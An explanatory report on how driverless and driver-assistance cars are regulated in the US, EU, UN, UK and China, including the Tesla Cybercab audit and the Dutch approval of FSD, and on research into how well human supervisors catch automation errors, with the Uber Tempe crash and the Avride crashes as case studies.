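In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). NHTSA investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to meet them. Ann Carlson, the agency's former acting head, told Insurance Journal (2025) that it can force a recall but cannot require approval before launch.

The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. None specifies how well software must drive, so a manufacturer could truthfully certify that a car meets them even if its software runs red lights. EVwire reports that NHTSA is developing requirements for driving behaviour, but for now the agency relies on its power to investigate defects.

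States fill some of the gap. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a test driver, testing without one and public deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. The DMV can also restrict a company's operations, as it did with Waymo on freeways. Texas has required an authorisation since May 28, 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích*. Operators there need insurance, a data recorder and a car that can reach a minimal risk condition, but they declare their own compliance with federal rules.

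The European Union (EU) uses type approval, in which a national authority assesses a design before anyone may sell it. For fully automated vehicles, a 2026 EU regulation leaves the assessment to these authorities or the test organisations they appoint. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, said such approvals were limited to small production series, though this may have changed since.

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first international rules for driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The same technical requirements take two legal forms, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. One, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's decisions. The other, a global technical regulation, lets a country write the requirements into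 its own law and keep self-certification.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, monitor their cars in service and show that the ADS drives at least as well as a competent human. That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison, because the average includes drunk drivers. Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* record that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Much will therefore depend on how well each authority can assess a safety case.

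Regulation 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027. The UN's treaty office received it on July 28, and governments have six months to object, according to a treaty notice (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require government authorisation for self-driving vehicles, judged against the standard of a careful and competent human driver. In 2025 the government planned to allow small driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. China's industry ministry approves car models before sale and authorised its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. China released a mandatory safety standard for ADSs in 2026, and suspended new Level 4 licences after the Wuhan outage.

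### The Cybercab audit

On September 3, 2026, Tesla put the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin. Tesla told NHTSA, the federal regulator, that it had certified that the cars met all applicable federal standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. It wants to know how far the certification relied on Tesla deciding that certain standards do not apply to such a car.

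A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) highlights the braking standard, FMVSS 135, which requires a foot control for the brakes. The agency also asked whether Tesla had certified the cars with temporary controls and then removed them, which could break the rule against disabling required safety equipment.

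Tesla answered by the October 30 deadline and marked the entire response confidential. Only a 30-page guide for emergency crews is public, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. NHTSA's chief counsel reviews requests for confidentiality. The agency has not said that the Cybercab violates any standard.

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox took a slower route. In 2022 it certified its own car, which has no manual controls, but it changed its approach about two years into an investigation, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox then applied for a two-year exemption from parts of eight standards for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, as PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026) explains.

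NHTSA approved the exemption on July 30, 2026. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) quotes the general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, who complained that there was "no data behind the promises". An exemption involves more outside review than self-certification, but the public may still see little evidence that the car drives safely.

In June 2026, NHTSA also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only automation can drive. The Next Web suggests that Tesla may have acted before a rule change rather than against a settled rule. This is a fair comment on policy but a weak legal defence, because NHTSA has stated that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes changing them.

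Neither the audit nor the new rule will establish whether the Cybercab is safe. Tesla could meet the braking standard by fitting a brake pedal that nobody used, and the car would drive as before.

### What removing the controls changes

Centrum.cz reports that a Cybercab passenger can press a button to stop the car and contact an operator. But nobody inside can steer around an obstacle or drive the car off a railway crossing.

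Most of this loss happens when the test driver leaves the car, whether or not the car keeps its steering wheel. Suppose the driver catches 95 percent of the software's dangerous errors. Without the driver, 20 times as many errors get through, so the software has to make one-twentieth as many dangerous errors as before to keep the risk the same.

Removing the steering wheel as well as the driver makes it harder to return to human drivers. When Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from freeways, it could keep testing there with people behind the wheel. A Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals cannot be tested that way. Tesla does have Cybercabs with these controls, but UA.News reports that they are usually engineering or test vehicles.

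Emergency crews can move a Cybercab with its touchscreen after a camera has checked their identification. This might work well after a minor breakdown, but a crash or an electrical fault could disable the screen or the camera. However, a passenger cannot grab the wheel or step on a pedal by mistake, which is a real benefit, though nobody has shown how large it is.

### The Dutch approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) on April 10, 2026, after 18 months of testing (The Next Web, *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised*, 2026). Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

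UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance but does not permit everything this system does. RDW therefore also used an EU exemption for new technology, according to *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety. Under the conditions in a European Commission document, the applicant must prove with test results that the technology provides at least the same level of safety as the rules it departs from.

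RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 RDW test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. It compared test cars using FSD with recent Teslas without it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

RDW published these totals but not the results, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. Outsiders therefore cannot check the comparison.

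RDW has also weakened its description of the result. When it announced the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in its later explanation it called the system "at least as safe". The weaker claim is enough for the legal test, but it compares the system only with other driver assistance. In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC argues that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assisted driving beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires.

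The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises a Reuters investigation that makes the comparison look even weaker. Tesla's "evidence dashboard" compared FSD cars driven by its professional engineers with cars driven by ordinary owners. Seven researchers told Reuters that the FSD cars had driven too few miles to compare crash rates. Tesla instead used measures such as hard braking and honking, some of which the researchers considered poor indicators of danger.

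A rough calculation supports the researchers. At the serious-injury crash rate in Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, the chance of even one such crash in 1.8 million kilometres would be only about one in five. RDW's test runs can show how the car handles particular situations, but the mileage provides almost no evidence about serious crashes.

The record since the approval is more informative. According to RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system by June "without any relevant incidents". At the benchmark rate, about three serious-injury crashes would have occurred over that distance. But RDW does not define "relevant". Dutch roads are also safer than American ones, so fewer crashes were likely. The record also reflects the drivers' vigilance, not just the software.

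RDW kept some control after the approval by requiring monthly reports instead of annual ones. In November it approved lowering the car's maximum speed from 50 percent above the speed limit to 10 percent above it (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a 50 km/h street, the maximum fell from 75 to 55 km/h, which roughly halves the braking distance.

Pressure for this change came from other governments. In *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*, Vimal (2026) reports that Sweden's transport authority had urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* describes the 10 percent cap as a compromise with Germany. RDW had allowed the larger margin after an 18-month review, so the additional reviewers made a difference.

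An EU committee may vote on the system on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. TechCentral.ie reports that if the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and other countries would have to withdraw their approvals based on it.

### Releasing in stages

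A developer can limit the harm from a wrong decision to release a driverless car by releasing it in stages. The developer first runs the car with test drivers, then without a driver and with only employees as passengers, then opens the service to the public in a limited area, and finally expands it.

Before the developer tests the system on public roads with a test driver, the system should have passed its component and track tests. The developer should also have measured whether test drivers can take over in time, for example by staging errors on a track.

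Before removing the test driver, the developer needs more evidence than a falling number of interventions. It should simulate what would have happened without each intervention and search the recordings for errors the driver missed. The car must also have reached a minimal risk condition by itself in staged failures, including failures of its sensors and data connection.

Carrying only employees protects paying passengers but not pedestrians, who face the same driverless car at this stage as at the next. The evidence on pedestrian safety therefore has to be complete before employee rides begin on public roads. Centrum.cz reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Tesla gave employees Cybercab rides on the grounds of its Texas factory while engineers tested the cars on public roads. Rides on private grounds are much safer for the public, but they provide little evidence of how the car handles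 city traffic.

In September, Tesla put more than 40 Cybercabs into service in limited parts of Austin. Suppose 40 cars each drive 150 miles a day for 90 days, or 540,000 miles in total, without an injury crash. By the 3/r rule, this shows only that their rate is below about 5.6 injury crashes per million miles, a limit above the human benchmark of 3.77 in Waymo's comparison. The fleet would need about 133 days without an injury crash to show that its rate is below the benchmark.

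If the company expanded to 1,000 cars after the 90 days, the fleet would drive 4.5 million miles in the next month. The earlier record would not rule out as many as 25 injury crashes in that month. A more cautious company would double the fleet and review the results before doubling it again.

Expansion also requires evidence that a small fleet cannot provide. A thousand stalled cars can block a city, where forty would only be a nuisance, so the company should rehearse a power cut and a lost data connection with as many simulated requests for help as the larger fleet would send. Before entering a new city or moving onto freeways, the company needs new evidence about those conditions and may need to put test drivers back in the cars to collect it.

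### Self-certification or prior approval

The best argument for self-certification is that delaying release can also lead to injuries. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At 17 million miles a month, keeping them off the road for one month would mean about 53 more injury crashes if people drove those miles instead. Road testing cannot prove in advance that a car is safe, so a regulator that insists on proof might never approve one.

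This argument depends on the car being safer than the drivers it replaces. Elon Musk used a version of it when he wrote that the delay to FSD in France "will result in deaths", as The News International reports. Tesla's published comparison cannot support his claim, because it could not compare crash rates.

The best argument for prior approval is that the developer holds most of the evidence and profits from a release, while other road users bear much of the risk. After the Cruise crash, California's regulator found that the company had failed to disclose the dragging. NHTSA did not ask how Tesla had certified the Cybercab until the car was in service, and the public still cannot read the answer. But prior approval helps only if the authority has the skill and independence to refuse. Emails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla pressed RDW to start testing quickly and disputed a €365,000 invoice,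 and that RDW proposed a less thorough review. RDW says it treats all manufacturers objectively and independently.

Self-certification works well for brakes, because NHTSA can buy a car and measure its stopping distance. No comparable test exists for driving in city traffic, so somebody outside the company should examine the safety case before the company removes the test driver. Delaying the 40-car fleet by three months would result in fewer than two additional injury crashes, even if its cars were as safe as Waymo's. There would be more additional crashes if the review also delayed later expansion, which is a good reason to begin it while test drivers are still in the cars.

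## How well people watch a machine that rarely fails

Reviewing a system while test drivers are still in the cars protects the public only if those drivers catch the system's errors. Owners of cars with driver assistance have to do the same job with far less training. In experiments, people get noticeably worse at this job in well under an hour, and some fail at it even while looking straight at the danger.

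### Why watching is hard

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He asked people to watch a pointer step around a dial and respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. After half an hour, they missed noticeably more of the jumps. Psychologists now call this decline the vigilance decrement.

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists conditions linked to the vigilance decrement, including long stretches on one task, too little stimulation and few events that need a response. A driver supervising good automation on an empty motorway faces all three at once. People in this state become drowsy or easily distracted, and drivers tend to start doing something else.

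Supervising also gives drivers almost no feedback. A driver who steers badly soon feels the car drift, but looking away usually has no consequence unless the car makes a mistake at that moment. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver looks away a third of the time. On average, the driver will cover 3,000 miles before an error happens while they are looking away. If the manufacturer makes errors ten times rarer, that average rises to 30,000 miles, which takes a typical American more than two years to drive, and by then looking away will have become a habit.

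### Forty minutes in a simulator

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, psychologists at Texas Tech University, measured how drivers' attention declines over time in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Their participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and had only to watch the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. Detections fell by 30 percent from the beginning to the end, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). Participants also rated the task as demanding and stressful, so supervising a car may be less restful than buyers expect.

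If a driver catches 90 percent of hazards at the start and 30 percent fewer by the end, the driver is then catching only 63 percent. The share missed rises from 10 percent to 37 percent, nearly four times as many.

In a follow-up study, drivers' ability to react to hazards that the automation could not detect fell by as much as 21 percent over 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). People who drive manually also get tired, but *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) found that the decline was steeper with automation.

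The size of the decline on real roads is much less certain. People may be careless in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. But to measure a detection rate within 40 minutes, an experimenter has to show many more hazards than a driver would normally meet, and frequent hazards are easier to watch for. A review led by Cabrall (2016) found little overlap between the classic laboratory tasks and those in published driving studies, and large differences between simulator and road experiments. There is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for treating 30 percent as a constant.

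### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

Keeping a driver's eyes on the road solves only part of the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised automation that worked without a mistake for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag in the lane, and the automation did not respond.

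The researchers had explained the system's limits to drivers and used reminders to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The reminders worked, in the sense that people looked where they should. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers, or 28 percent, hit the object while looking at it. (With a group this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 39 percent.)

Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, examined the responses of 76 drivers. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded, but their trust in the automation did. Only drivers who had trusted it to avoid the object crashed, and some of them never touched the wheel before the impact.

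Victor and colleagues explain this as a mismatch of expectations. The drivers saw the obstacle but thought the car would deal with it, and by the time they realised it would not, they had too little road left. A camera pointed at the driver's face can't easily prevent this, because the driver is already looking at the road.

The test was harsh in one respect, because the automation had never failed before and participants had less reason to doubt it than an owner whose car brakes for shadows every week. But they had seen only half an hour of perfect driving, much less than owners of good systems see.

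A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found a milder version of the same problem. Drivers supervising hands-off automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than when they drove themselves, and had less time left before a collision. Most people who drove manually acted before the hazard became urgent, for example by slowing when they saw a pedestrian approach the kerb. A supervisor has little reason to act that early, since the car may be about to do so anyway.

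### How far a car travels before someone takes over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that people need about 2.7 seconds on average to take control.

A car at 65 mph covers about 95 feet per second, so it travels roughly 257 feet in that time before the driver begins to slow it. Firm braking on a dry road adds about 200 feet. To stop in time, the driver must start responding when the obstacle is still about 460 feet away. A driver who takes five seconds to respond covers that whole distance before braking and hits the obstacle at full speed.

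Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the analysis used the mean takeover time from each experiment, so individual drivers could have been much slower, and that collisions come from these slow outliers. The mean and the spread rose together, so whatever slows the typical driver probably delays the slowest ones even more. The analysis also did not measure how well people drove after taking over.

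According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, drivers took over control faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a phone or doing another visual task, and when a sound or vibration alerted them to take over. They were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

In similar test-track experiments, drivers crashed less often if the car prompted them to take over before they reached the obstacle. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) studied silent failures of automated steering, in which the car gives no such prompt. Response times depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally busy the driver was. A model fitted to these results predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

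### When the machine gives wrong advice

People can also be misled when they are fully alert and the machine waits for their decision. The clearest recent test is from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases.

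Doctors in the group with planted errors scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 21). If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the difference on those cases was about 28 points.

However, the trial had no group that worked without AI. Part of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice, which one group had in all six cases and the other in only three. The trial therefore shows that doctors failed to correct many of the errors, but not how much worse they did than they would have without the suggestions.

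In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that, unlike the trial, measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of people alone or AI alone.

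Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended on which was better at the task. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent. Together they reached 69 percent, so people had overruled the AI too often when it was right. In another, people classified images of birds with 81 percent accuracy and the AI with 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. People who are better than the AI at a task can apparently also tell when to ignore it.

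If driving follows this pattern, a supervisor helps most while the software still drives worse than a person, and may do net harm once the software drives better. But the experiments mostly involved separate judgments, each with the AI's answer on display. A supervising driver must also notice, without a prompt and after an uneventful hour, that a judgment is needed. The experiments don't measure this, so their figures probably overstate how well supervision works.

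### The crash in Tempe

The most thoroughly documented failure of a test driver happened in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs it from the car's data and cameras. Uber's self-driving division was testing a modified Volvo on an 11.2-mile loop, and the software had been driving for about 19 minutes. At 9:58 pm, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

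| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did | Where the test driver was looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still, or driving along the next lane | Down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane | Down |
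| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her | Down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second | Down |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | At the road |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, when she was about 350 feet away. But every time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never tracked her steady movement towards the car's lane. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and test drivers told investigators that they routinely met people doing so. The company's training also included dummies that stepped into the road. Uber knew about this situation but left it out of the software and relied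 on its test drivers to handle it.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they programmed the software to do nothing for one second whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g or applying the brakes very suddenly. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the test driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

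After the delay, the car braked if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it only sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit Herzberg at a little over 30 mph if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, while still building up its braking as gradually as Uber's limits required. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. A pedestrian is much more likely to survive being hit at that speed than at 39 mph.

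The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

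The result may be optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about the top speed for which the pedestrian function was intended. But in a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the same car model also avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

### What the test driver was doing

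Before setting out, the test driver had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel about a third of a mile, without incident.

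She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. That is a fair conclusion, but a driver with the average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds might have braked too late to stop, and would have hit her at a much lower speed instead.

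The driver's earlier experience with the car was also misleading. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software disengaged and sounded an alert, and she took control three seconds later. An experience like that teaches a driver to expect an alert when the car needs help, but in the crash, the alert came only a fifth of a second before impact.

She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, covering about 820 miles. She had three weeks' training, no disciplinary record and an award for her performance. Uber filmed her as she worked, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched the recordings before the crash. Supervisors checked videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 test drivers breaking the ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. The company should have realised from this that the behaviour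 was common.

### From two people to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat beside them and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, such as Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019).

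Uber argued that the tablet made recording simple enough for one person. The NTSB accepted that it was simpler but noted that the driver now had to look away from the road to do it. A colleague in the next seat could also have seen the hazard, or at least noticed that the driver was watching a television show. By March 2018, Uber had disabled the factory braking, delayed its own braking and removed the second person, and each decision left more for the remaining driver to catch.

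### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of test drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

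It is debatable whether the driver belongs at the top of that list. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that blame should take account of what a supervising driver is able to do, because long periods of monitoring impair a person's ability to respond. The argument does little to excuse this driver, who set up her phone before the car had left the garage and had a clear view of a person in the road. It is much stronger as a criticism of Uber. With 254 test drivers in Tempe, the company had to expect that some would stop watching, and it could have planned for that without knowing which ones.

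The NTSB made several recommendations, which it has no power to enforce. It asked NHTSA to require every company testing automated vehicles on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and to evaluate whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including how it monitors its test drivers. It asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test, with a plan for handling inattentive drivers, and to have experts review each application. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

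Uber stopped testing for nine months and then resumed on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

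### Avride's 16 crashes

Eight years later, test drivers again failed to prevent crashes, this time in cars that carried paying passengers on Uber's ride-hailing platform. NHTSA opened an investigation on May 6, 2026, into Avride, which runs automated Hyundais in Dallas and Austin. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes, one with an alleged minor injury. In every crash, the software was driving while a person in the driver's seat supervised it.

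Videos showed Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects that stuck into the lane. The Next Web reports that one car clipped the open door of a parked pickup truck and another struck a dumpster. According to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026), only one crash report mentioned that the test driver had tried to intervene.

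Avride replied that its cars were mostly moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events (Carrier Management, 2026). Other road users may well have triggered some of the crashes, but that does not explain a collision with a dumpster.

The 16 crashes do not show that Avride's test drivers were bad at their job, because crashes are only the errors that nobody caught. The drivers' catch rate would be 99 percent if they had prevented another 1,600 crashes, but 50 percent if they had prevented another 16. To work out the actual rate, NHTSA needs the number of times drivers took over and an estimate of what would have happened if they had not. Avride considered its disengagement and near-miss records in its review that summer, but its later recall report gives no figures from them.

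On August 19, Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which refers to 21 incidents instead of 16, the company admits that its cars could veer or merge into an adjacent lane with so little warning that the test driver had "inadequate time to intervene effectively". This explanation is plausible for sideswipes. If two cars drive side by side five feet apart and one moves sideways at four feet per second, they touch after 1.25 seconds, less than half the average takeover time. But the explanation is also convenient for Avride, because it attributes the crashes to software the company had already corrected rather than to its drivers' attention.

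This explanation is less convincing when a car fails to slow for a stopped vehicle, because an attentive driver can see that coming. Even so, the driver may wait too long for the car to act, as Victor's drivers showed.

By late April, Avride had restricted its cars' lane changes and stopped them from starting one when the software predicted a conflict. It later added a warning to the test driver of a possible collision. The restrictions should help more than the warning, which gives the driver too little time if it sounds only after the car has begun to swerve.

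### What helps, and for how long

*Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016) reports more encouraging findings. Participants did visual tasks of different lengths and then saw a road scene. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard ahead. A person who looks up in time can apparently recognise an obvious danger at once. But the participants only had to press a button, and they were told when to look.

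Training can help drivers anticipate failures that have visible signs. DeGuzman (2019) taught 16 drivers to recognise situations that their automation could not handle. They put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner in these situations than when the automation failed without a recognisable cause. The changes in where they looked beforehand were all under 10 percent. Every driver received the training, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from it. It also did not test whether drivers would remember the training months later.

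Training has done less to stop people missing problems that the automation fails to report, and these missed problems are the greater danger for a supervising driver. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues report that people taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong directives in a flight simulation but missed just as many problems that the automated aid had failed to report.

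In the same experiment, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make each kind of error. This casts some doubt on the view that Uber only needed to keep its second person. Each person can rely on the machine or on the other person. As with two sensors that share a weakness, the second person adds little if both stop watching for the same reason.

A pair is likely to work better if the second person has a separate duty to check the first. In Uber's later arrangement, the person in the passenger seat recorded events and also watched the road as a backup. Even a second person who noticed none of the software's errors could have objected to the operator watching a television show. Uber published no figures on how many more errors its pairs caught.

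Better evidence supports having people take manual control from time to time. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display during a simulated flight while doing other tasks by hand. After about 40 minutes, some of them controlled the engine task manually for ten minutes before the automation resumed. This group then detected significantly more of the automation's failures than people who had only monitored it, and the benefit lasted through the remaining 40 minutes or so of the experiment. A test driver could similarly drive by hand for part of every hour, though the car would then cover fewer automated miles.

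Mackworth found that people also kept up their performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. After the crash, Uber limited its test drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Two hours is three times as long as the 40 minutes in which the detection rate of Greenlee's participants fell by nearly a third. Two trained people in a car on a loop of about 20 minutes could change places after every lap.

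## Keeping a supervising driver attentive

Private owners have no employer to review recordings of their driving and no colleague to take the wheel after each lap, so the car has to check whether they are paying attention. It can measure only outward signs, such as a hand on the wheel or a face turned towards the road, and a driver can show those signs while thinking about something else.

### Six ways to keep a driver involved

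The simplest check measures torque, the slight twist that a hand applies to the steering wheel. A driver who rests a hand lightly on the wheel may apply too little torque and get a warning, while a weight fixed to one side of the rim can apply enough to prevent the warning with nobody holding on. In 2018 NHTSA told the maker of one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. The torque sensor also can't detect where the driver is looking, even when a hand is on the wheel.

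A camera facing the driver can monitor attention better than a sensor that measures torque on the steering wheel. Software estimates which way the head is turned and, in more precise systems, where the eyes are pointing. Dark glasses can hide the eyes, and a phone held just above the wheel is so close to the line of sight to the road that the software may not detect that the driver is looking at it. Drivers can also cover the lens, which weakens the monitoring if the car then falls back on torque sensing.

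Most systems respond to inattention with escalating warnings, which typically start with a message on the screen, add a sound and end with the car slowing down or driver assistance switching off. Drivers can learn to nudge the wheel at the first message and go back to what they were doing.

A lockout stops drivers from using the system after they ignore too many warnings. It has to last long enough to deter them, because a lockout that ends when they park and restart the car delays them by only a minute. A lockout also applies only to inattention that the sensors detect.

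Carmakers can also limit where the system switches on. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, works only on roads that the company has mapped. Drivers cannot easily get around this limit, but the map does not show fog or sun glare.

Finally, a car can share the steering, letting the driver steer around a pothole and then resuming. This gives drivers a reason to keep hold of the wheel, although no design can make an unwilling driver take part. If the system resists the driver's steering or switches itself off in response, drivers learn to leave it alone.

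IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 driver-assistance systems in 2024. It judged only one acceptable and 11 poor.

### Twelve drivers on English roads

For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 people driving a Tesla Model S with an early version of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Each person drove for about 40 minutes on public roads and motorways in Warwickshire. The researchers reminded them that they were always responsible for the car.

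The car displayed a "hold steering wheel" message after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel and added a tone 15 seconds later. At 70 mph, a car travels nearly a mile and a half in those 75 seconds. Eleven of the 12 drivers triggered the message at least once, and drivers did not respond to seven of the 20 messages until the tone sounded.

One driver missed the message on the display because they were looking outside the car. The tone then confused the driver, and a safety driver in the passenger seat had to explain what to do. So a driver who watches the road as instructed is more likely to miss a silent warning on the dashboard.

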